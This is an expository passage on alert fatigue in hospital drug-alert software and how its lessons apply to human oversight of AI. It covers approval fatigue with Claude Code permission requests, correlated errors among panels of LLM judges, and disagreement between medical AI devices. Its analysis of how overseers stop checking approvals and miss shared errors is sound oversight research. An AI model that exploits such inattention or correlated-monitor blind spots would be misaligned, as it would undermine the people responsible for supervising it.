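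Some of the variation in override rates in Seoul seems to reflect doctors' judgement. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent, perhaps because they take more care when a mistake could be fatal. Junior doctors overrode 64% of their alerts, compared with 56% for senior faculty. Yoo and colleagues conclude that even experienced doctors benefit from the software. But the junior doctors also received far more alerts, about 260 each compared with 17 for each faculty member, so their higher rate may have had more to do with volume than with experience.

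The Birmingham figures suggest that the hospital had both bad alerts and inattentive doctors. Doctors there overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Many of these overrides were justified. The ordered drug matched the drug recorded as the cause of the allergy in only 9.7% of alerts, and in 52% the patient had already received the ordered drug after the allergy was recorded. Yet doctors also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, nearly the same rate as for reactions such as itching. If they had been reading each alert, they would probably have treated the two kinds more differently. Some told the researchers informally that they anticipate false alerts and choose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

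Wrongly overriding a drug alert can injure patients. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, 5.5 million of them wrongly, and that about 196,600 patients were harmed as a result. That is about one wrong override in ten, and about one case of harm for every 28 wrong overrides. Because most wrong overrides do no harm, the habit is hard to correct through experience.

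### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Even a good alert is usually wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of orders are harmful and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 10,000 orders, the results would be:

| | Harmful orders | Harmless orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

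Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, are true. The software wrongly flags one harmless order in ten, but there are 99 harmless orders for every harmful one. Catching every harmful order would barely help, since 100 of 1,090 alerts, or 9%, would be true. Raising the specificity to 99% would help much more, because false alarms would fall from 990 to 99 and nearly half of all alerts would be true.

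A doctor who overrides every alert in this example is defaulting, but it feels like good judgement because the doctor is right 92% of the time. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the opening section's worked conflict, ignoring all 1,080 alerts would cause 1,800 units of harm (90 missed dangers × 20), while obeying them all would cause 990. Examining each alert could cause less harm than either, if the doctor had time.

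Designers often choose this imbalance deliberately. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, makers of alarms in nearly all safety-related work set the threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible. The frequent false alarms can reduce people's trust, so they respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry wolf phenomenon.

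The proportion of useful alerts in real care can be similarly low. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven gave a doctor good reason to act before the patient's next regular visit. This matches the calculation partly by luck, because some of the other alerts were about real risks that the doctor was already managing and were therefore redundant rather than false.

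### Overload and learned distrust

People call the resulting loss of response alert fatigue, but the term covers at least two mechanisms. One is overload, when so many alerts arrive that a doctor cannot pick out the important ones and misses even good ones. The other is learned distrust, when a doctor who has found that alerts are usually wrong may discount the next one even if few are arriving. These problems need different remedies. Switching off half the alerts at random would halve the load, but in the example above 8% of the remainder would still be true, so doctors would have no better reason to trust them.

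Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested overload against the related idea of desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect simply because people keep seeing it. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Each clinician typically received around 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders for things such as vaccinations.

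The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients the clinician saw made no difference. To test whether clinicians became desensitised over time, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccinations, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

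This is fairly good evidence that crowding matters, though the study was observational and six reminders are few. It doesn't rule out learned distrust. Repeated reminders take up clinicians' attention, but clinicians also learn from them that the system tends to report things they already know, so the effect of repetition fits both explanations. The study could show little either way about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall. After overriding a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

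Ancker and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. In one, the response rate to alerts inviting doctors to enrol patients in a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. In another, doctors wrongly overrode interaction alerts more often when many unimportant alerts arrived at the same time, which suggests overload. But a review of override rates found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

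The best evidence that clinicians distrust alerts comes from asking them. *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon* describes staff who mistrusted a new set of alerts because older, unrelated ones had been inaccurate. "It's not about the tool, it's about the culture history," one nurse wrote. The new alerts also made mistakes, treating any prescription more than a year old as inactive. This annoyed a doctor who wrote two-year prescriptions so that patients would keep taking their medicines. Distrust can be reversed, however, as some colleagues came to rely on the alerts more once they became convinced of their accuracy. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distrusted alerts completely without being overloaded by them, saying that they were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them and so felt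 no fatigue.

### Ranking and removing alerts

One remedy is to vary how alerts look according to the severity of the danger. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed alerts differently for each tier of severity, while the other displayed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts over a year, doctors complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%.

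Doctors accepted 100% of the top-tier alerts because they could not continue with the order, and these alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009). The second tier is a better test because doctors could override those alerts. They accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other hospital. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the tiered hospital also made doctors take some action before proceeding, so the extra effort may have mattered as much as the ranking.

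More recent figures show the same steep drop between tiers. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions concerned, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). Some of the difference must reflect how serious the problems were, because the hospital gave the lowest level to the least risky ones.

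A hospital can also remove the less important alerts. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* summarises a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. The trial tested software that gave alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care, and patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. This is stronger evidence than a lower override rate because it concerns what patients received.

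*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports experts' view that the severity of an interaction should depend mainly on the risks and benefits of giving the two drugs together. The benefit depends on the patient, but companies that sell the alert rules do not have the patient's details, so they grade interactions for a generic case. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe if doctors have an easy alternative, because they then have less reason to accept any risk. A short list of alerts that suits intensive care may therefore be wrong for a family doctor.

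Hospitals can use information about the patient to remove many other alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Birmingham hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had taken the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The higher figure includes some who had received it only earlier, and one of those doses might have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure assumes that patients who received the drug tolerated it.

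A system can also wait before repeating an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied painkiller warnings based on patients' genes. Doctors were more likely to accept the warnings if more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription, and the paper suggests letting doctors "snooze" such an alert for a year.

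### The hard stop that worked too well

Software could prevent doctors from ignoring a warning about a serious danger. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in 2010. The warning was about prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", in an account of the trial by Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

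The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one, ordering both drugs triggered a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The other group had the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57.2% in the first group and 13.5% in the second.

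After six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that giving other patients the usual procedure would be unethical.

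The trial shows that compliance can be a poor measure of success. Each patient whose treatment was delayed probably counted as a success, because the clinician had not reordered the drug. Some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV, and about 300 a year received them at two of the university's hospitals. An alert that a doctor can dismiss only advises, but a hard stop takes over part of the overseer's job by blocking the order without information about why the patient needs the drug.

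Alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. In one exception, infections rose after an alert encouraged surgeons to stop preventive antibiotics sooner. An alert can improve care even if doctors override most of its warnings, provided they accept some of the important ones.

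### Filters that learn from data

Machine learning can help remove false alarms without asking experts to review thousands of rules. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of data to predict when staff would dismiss an alert. They then examined how the model made its predictions and turned the patterns into suggested changes to the rules (VUMC News, *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams*, 2024). Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts (Medical Xpress, 2024).

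Other systems look for unusual prescriptions directly. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies, describes MedAware, a commercial program at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rules, it generated close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. At two hospitals in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid, far above the 8% in the calculation. But the existing software there would not have given 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. The two programs were looking for largely different dangers, so a hospital that replaced one with the other might get fewer false alarms but also lose some true ones, and counting alerts would not show how many dangers the new program missed.

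Many of the newer methods have had only limited tests. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads doctors' free-text notes about past reactions. It outperformed ordinary rules, but only on invented patients. Another 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that tiered alerts, mandatory override reasons and machine-learning filters have each proved feasible in single-site studies.

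A more basic problem is that a filter trained on dismissals alone learns the doctors' habits along with their judgement. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to train medical AI, whereas earlier research used them mainly to judge the software. This is sensible when an override reflects knowledge that the software lacks. But in Birmingham a model that always predicted "override" would be right 98.9% of the time, and a filter built on it would hide every allergy alert, including those for life-threatening reactions. The Vanderbilt team reduced this risk by comparing the suggestions with what clinicians thought was good practice.

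### Permission requests from AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of interruptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

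Permission requests resemble drug alerts in that someone answers the same kind of question many times a day, nearly always with the same answer. But a drug alert appears because a rule has flagged a possible danger, whereas a permission request may appear for a routine command. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user would approve about 97% of them. To judge these approvals, someone would have to go back over a sample to see which were mistakes, as reviewers do with patient charts in hospitals.

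The habit also leads to opposite errors. A doctor who clicks through an alert rejects the software's advice and risks relying on it too little, while a user who clicks through a permission request accepts the agent's proposal and risks relying on it too much. Both let the original plan go ahead because that takes the least effort.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that the same people can be critical when a question is worth their time, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger. The company published these figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly.

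### How many disagreements to show

The drug alerts suggest that showing an overseer every disagreement between two AI advisers would often fail, and the same arithmetic shows when. Suppose that adviser A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, adviser B does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 questions, A gets 100 wrong, and B contradicts it on 90 of those. B also contradicts A on 990 of the 9,900 questions that A gets right. The overseer would see 1,080 disagreements and find A at fault in 90 of them, as in the table above, and would soon learn to side with A without checking.

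If B were also right 99% of the time, there would be only 198 disagreements, and they would be well worth reading because A would be wrong in half of them. A weak second adviser can therefore make oversight worse by using up attention, even though it catches many of the first one's mistakes. Correlated errors make this problem worse. If the weaker B shared half of A's mistakes but was still right 90% of the time, there would be 1,000 disagreements and A would be wrong in only 50.

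A system should therefore record every disagreement but interrupt the overseer only when one adviser warns of a serious danger that the overseer could still prevent. This fits Sasahara and colleagues' advice to preserve such minority warnings. The system could list the other disagreements for the overseer to consult, though he or she may never do so, since the lowest tier of hospital reminders changed almost nothing. Once the overseer has settled a disagreement, the system should not raise it again unless the facts have changed.

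The system should rarely block an action until the overseer resolves the disagreement, and there should be a quick way to bypass the block in urgent cases. The organisation also needs to know whether its overseers are still reading the disagreements they are shown. The dismissal rate doesn't measure this, but the organisation can have someone re-examine a random sample of the disagreements that overseers dismissed, along with some that the system never showed them.

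## Panels of AI systems and what their agreement is worth

An overseer with two advisers can learn only whether they agree, but with nine, the overseer can count votes, often using software. For example, developers grading a chatbot's answers may have several language models judge each answer and accept the majority verdict. This works very well when the advisers make independent errors, but language models often make the same errors.

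### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each adviser is right with a probability p above one half, and that the advisers' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the panel grows. The advisers don't all need the same accuracy, but assuming that they do keeps the arithmetic simple.

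Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%.

As with repeated runs of one model, voting lowers accuracy when the advisers are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of nine 26.7%. Even an adviser with a good average can have less than a 50% chance of being right on a particular question.

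### Why even a good panel looks divided

Condorcet's theorem describes how often the majority is right, but an overseer who sees the votes also sees the dissent. Sasahara and colleagues worked out how often to expect it under the theorem's own assumptions. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side, because a single dissenter could just be one adviser's slip. For n advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

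1 − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p) − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q).

The first subtracted term is the probability that at most one adviser is wrong, and the second is the probability that at most one is right. Every other outcome is a visible split.

For 20 advisers with 90% accuracy, the first subtracted term is 0.9¹⁹ × 2.9, or about 0.39, and the second is negligible. The panel splits visibly about 61% of the time, although its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. On average, two of the 20 will dissent, so an overseer who treated every split as a warning would doubt most of the panel's correct answers.

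The size of the majority still matters. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3 and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so six votes on each side cancel out. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the remaining two votes give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Two advisers who agreed would provide the same evidence as this panel of 14.

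Sasahara and colleagues also found that when advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split visibly than to reach a correct majority. This first happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. It never happens at 80% or above. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, where p is each adviser's accuracy and q is 1 − p. These factors are equal when p = 4q, which is 80% accuracy. Below that, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority.

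The boundary is of limited use to an overseer, because a split and a correct majority usually occur together. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, both occur on 89% of questions. The boundary also depends on the advisers' accuracy on the question at hand, which an overseer seldom knows. If advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest, they still average 70%, but a panel of 14 is more likely to have a correct majority than a split. Some dissent is normal, so a panel that almost never shows any deserves a closer look.

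### When advisers share their mistakes

Real advisers' errors are seldom independent. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, at two levels of correlation. If the errors were independent, such a panel would split visibly on 95% of questions and be unanimously wrong on about one in 20 million. At the weaker level of correlation, it split on 82.5% of questions and was unanimously wrong on about one in 2,000. At the stronger level, it split on 63% and was unanimously wrong on about one in 66. Correlation made the panels appear to agree more often, but it also made their unanimous answers less reliable.

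A simple way to express this loss is the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the average correlation between two advisers' errors. To calculate it, someone marks each adviser's answers to a set of questions as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then averages the correlations across all pairs of advisers. If r is 0, two advisers' errors are independent, and if r is 1, the two are wrong on exactly the same questions. Two advisers who are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% of them at r = 0, about 17% at r = 0.39 and 30% at r = 1.

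The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The average of n equally correlated votes fluctuates as much as the average of this smaller number of independent votes, and the same reasoning applies to averages of forecasts. If r is 0.25, ten advisers are worth about 3.1 independent votes and a thousand are worth just under 4. Adding advisers can never raise the total above 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of nine language models was worth. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine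 judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges would have been worth 1.96.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their 319 unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. The majority was right on 72.0% of all pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

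Voting would still have helped an overseer who did not know which judge was best, because the average judge was right on about 67.5% of the pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" on those pairs may be defensible readings. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the judges were worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

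More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a standard method that estimates each judge's pattern of errors, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Such methods usually assume that the judges are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that ignoring the dependence between judges can produce wrong answers with high confidence.

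Suppose adviser A, who is right 80% of the time, answers yes, while advisers B and C, who are each right 70% of the time, answer no. If all three are independent, A's answer gives odds of 4 to 1 for yes, and B's and C's answers together give odds of (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1 for no, so no is the better answer. If C copies B, their two votes count as one, the odds for no fall to 2.3 to 1, and yes becomes the better answer with a probability of 63%.

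### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest of these measurements compares models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

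Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated advisers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did, which suggests that shared origins matter too. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

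When one model grades another and both choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), whose results Kim and colleagues describe as similar, reports that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, so two good models don't count as similar merely because they are both usually right.

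The most closely related panel is one model asked the same question repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who put each question to an OpenAI model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. These models are old and their error rates are out of date, but the comparison shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

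Part of the consistency had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. An overseer can run this check without knowing the correct answers. If a model's choice changes with the order, the model probably has no stable answer to the question.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from their general habits in choosing options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, too few to rule out chance. A few of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models that Ding compared chose D, while the key listed B.

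### Whether to choose a different model or a better one

A common remedy is to pair models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested something close to this with 15 downloadable models from five families. They studied false agreement, in which two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates a and b, and r is the correlation between those errors, then

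false agreement = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The researchers obtained each model's judgements from its written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, r also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

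The formula helps explain why the remedy is weak. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. An overseer who replaces an accurate model with a weaker one for diversity may therefore end up with more shared mistakes.

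An overseer can trust stronger models' answers more even if higher correlation makes the second opinion a poorer check on the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that two newer models each accept only 5% of false claims but their correlation has risen to 0.6. The formula then gives a false agreement rate of 3.1%, compared with 9.8% for the older pair. But the second model now catches only 38% of the first one's mistakes, down from 51%.

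### What comparing pairs cannot reveal

The effective number of votes depends only on pairs of advisers, and this can hide important differences between panels. Imagine two panels of three advisers who answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both, every adviser is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on four. That is exactly what independence predicts for pairs, so r is 0 and each panel is worth three votes. But the errors can still fall in different places:

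| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 48 | 52 |
| One wrong | 48 | 36 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 12 |
| All three wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Majority right | 96 | 88 |

Panel 2's majority makes three times as many mistakes as Panel 1's, but Panel 1 gives four wrong unanimous answers and Panel 2 gives none. An overseer who wants the best answer to every question should prefer Panel 1, and one who acts only on unanimous advice should prefer Panel 2.

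Arbitration also cannot help when every adviser is wrong, if the overseer must choose one of their answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them or rule for picking a model could have been right on more than 94.8%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, so either method could have added at most about 11 percentage points.

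Estimates based on the correlations between pairs put the rate of total failure at 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval, 3.0% to 8.1%, is entirely above those estimates.

Multiple-choice tests can make a panel look safer than it would be for a person who asks an open question, because at least one member of a large panel can guess the right option by luck. Chen compared the models' answers to 79 science questions with and without a list of options. Every model was wrong on the same ten questions when there were no options, but with options there was almost never a question that every model got wrong.

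A low rate of total failure does not guarantee that a vote will help either. Chen tested every trio from a set of 15 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were similarly accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points, although the gain varied with how Chen divided the samples.

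### Medical devices that rarely agree

Medical AI seems to have the opposite problem. The seven chest X-ray devices in the Sheffield comparison scored only 0.24 for agreement, which EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* interprets to mean that the devices often flagged different patients. General-purpose models can disagree just as much. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* reports agreement of 0.38 between GPT, Gemini and Claude on whether a chest X-ray showed a breathing tube, and close to zero for one type of heart catheter.

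AI advisers can have a low agreement score because some flag many more patients than others, so a low score doesn't show that their errors are independent or that a vote among them would be very reliable. In Sheffield, the device with the lowest specificity would have flagged about 2,100 of the patients without a visible cancer, and the one with the highest about 80. Even if every patient on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the two devices would disagree about roughly 2,000 people. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* reports no agreement among high-specificity and standard-specificity models, which fits this explanation.

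*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* found a similar contrast between two commercial products. One was more sensitive to fractures, lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific for the same findings. A vote between such devices combines two different trade-offs between missed findings and false alarms, so its result depends partly on how many of each kind the hospital happened to buy.

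A small Finnish study shows how little independence may lie behind a disagreement. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2026), in *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs*, ran two commercial devices, BoneView and RBfracture, on 123 knee X-rays to look for fluid in the joint. Radiologists had judged that 69 of the knees contained fluid. The devices' agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, the two-adviser counterpart of the Sheffield scale. The published counts give this breakdown:

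| Devices reporting fluid | X-rays | Fluid present |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28 | 28 |
| RBfracture only | 29 | 24 |
| BoneView only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 65 | 16 |

The devices disagreed on 30 X-rays, nearly a quarter of the total, but BoneView found only one of the 17 cases of fluid that RBfracture missed. Huhtanen and colleagues concluded that the disagreement mostly reflected different thresholds and that using both devices gave almost no benefit over using RBfracture alone.

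Agreement between the two devices was excellent evidence when both reported fluid, but when both reported no fluid, they were wrong in 16 of 65 cases, or about a quarter. When only RBfracture reported fluid, it was right in 24 of 29 cases. An overseer who trusted agreement and distrusted disagreement would therefore have misread these results. The sample is small, and more than half of these injured knees contained fluid, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. Still, the table shows why an overseer should check what proved true in past cases with the same combination of answers.

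When devices disagree, an overseer can therefore mistake one device's lower threshold for an independent discovery, or dismiss a useful device because another often contradicts it. The overseer can also take agreement as confirmation when several devices are repeating the same mistake. Experiments are needed to show how people actually respond to united and divided panels.

### Estimating dependence from past cases

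An overseer who has past cases with known answers can measure dependence among advisers directly. The overseer first runs every adviser on the same cases, without letting any see another's answer, and records which advisers were wrong on each.

Suppose that in 400 yes-or-no cases adviser A was wrong 40 times and adviser B 60 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 400 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 6 cases. If the records show 24, the correlation is

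(0.06 − 0.10 × 0.15) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.42.

The records also show how often the advisers were right when they agreed, which is easier to use than the correlation. They agreed in 348 cases and were right in 324 of them, or 93%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 98%. For a small panel, the overseer can make the same count for every pattern of votes without calculating the correlation. It is best to count "yes" and "no" answers separately, as the knee X-rays show, and easy and hard cases too if there are enough of each.

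It takes many test cases to measure how often a panel makes a rare error. Chen found no question that all 52 models in one test got wrong, but the test had only 130 questions, so the true rate of unanimous error could still have been as high as about 3%. To be 95% confident that a panel is unanimously wrong on fewer than 1% of cases, an overseer would need about 300 test cases with no such failure. The test cases should resemble the ones the panel will face, and the overseer has to repeat the test when a supplier updates a model.

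### When nobody knows the right answers

An overseer who doesn't know the right answers can still use disagreement to estimate the least often that advisers are wrong. If two advisers contradict each other on 30% of questions that have one right answer, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum on their error rates, because two advisers who always agree could always be wrong.

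Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with the rate their formula predicts for a panel whose errors are independent. Fewer splits than expected may indicate correlated errors, but easy questions or advisers of unequal accuracy can also reduce splits. The formula also requires an estimate of the advisers' accuracy, which usually comes from questions with known answers. Panels with correlated errors can even split more often than independent ones. In one example from Sasahara and colleagues, four advisers with 70% accuracy and positively correlated errors split two against two on 40% of questions, compared with 26% under independence.

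An overseer who sees only how the votes divide cannot tell the two imaginary panels above apart, because each is unanimous on 52 questions and divides two to one on 48. One panel is sometimes unanimously wrong and the other never is, but the overseer can learn this only by checking the votes against the correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those both also accept the true claim. The check proves the six shared errors. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which can't be told apart from a correct answer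 without an answer key. In tests on the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, so a panel that passes it may still share many errors.

Another AI used to supply the missing answers may share the panel's mistakes and mark them correct. Ordinary records can also hide shared mistakes. If a hospital orders further tests only for patients whom at least one device flags, it will learn about false alarms but may never learn about cancers that every device missed. The Sheffield researchers avoided some of this bias by checking cancer diagnoses up to August 2021 for patients X-rayed between July 2020 and February 2021, whatever the devices reported. An overseer who cannot wait that long can have an expert examine a random sample of the cases that the whole panel cleared.

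## Experiments in which people see several AI opinions

The value of a panel depends partly on what its overseer does with the votes. Researchers study this by giving people questions with known answers, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording when they follow it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

In many of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The first answer lets researchers tell whether the advice persuaded the participant or the participant already agreed with it.

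If the participant's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, therefore use two measures of appropriate reliance:

- *Switching to correct advice* (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). Among the cases in which the participant was wrong and the advice was right, this is the share in which the participant changed to the right answer.
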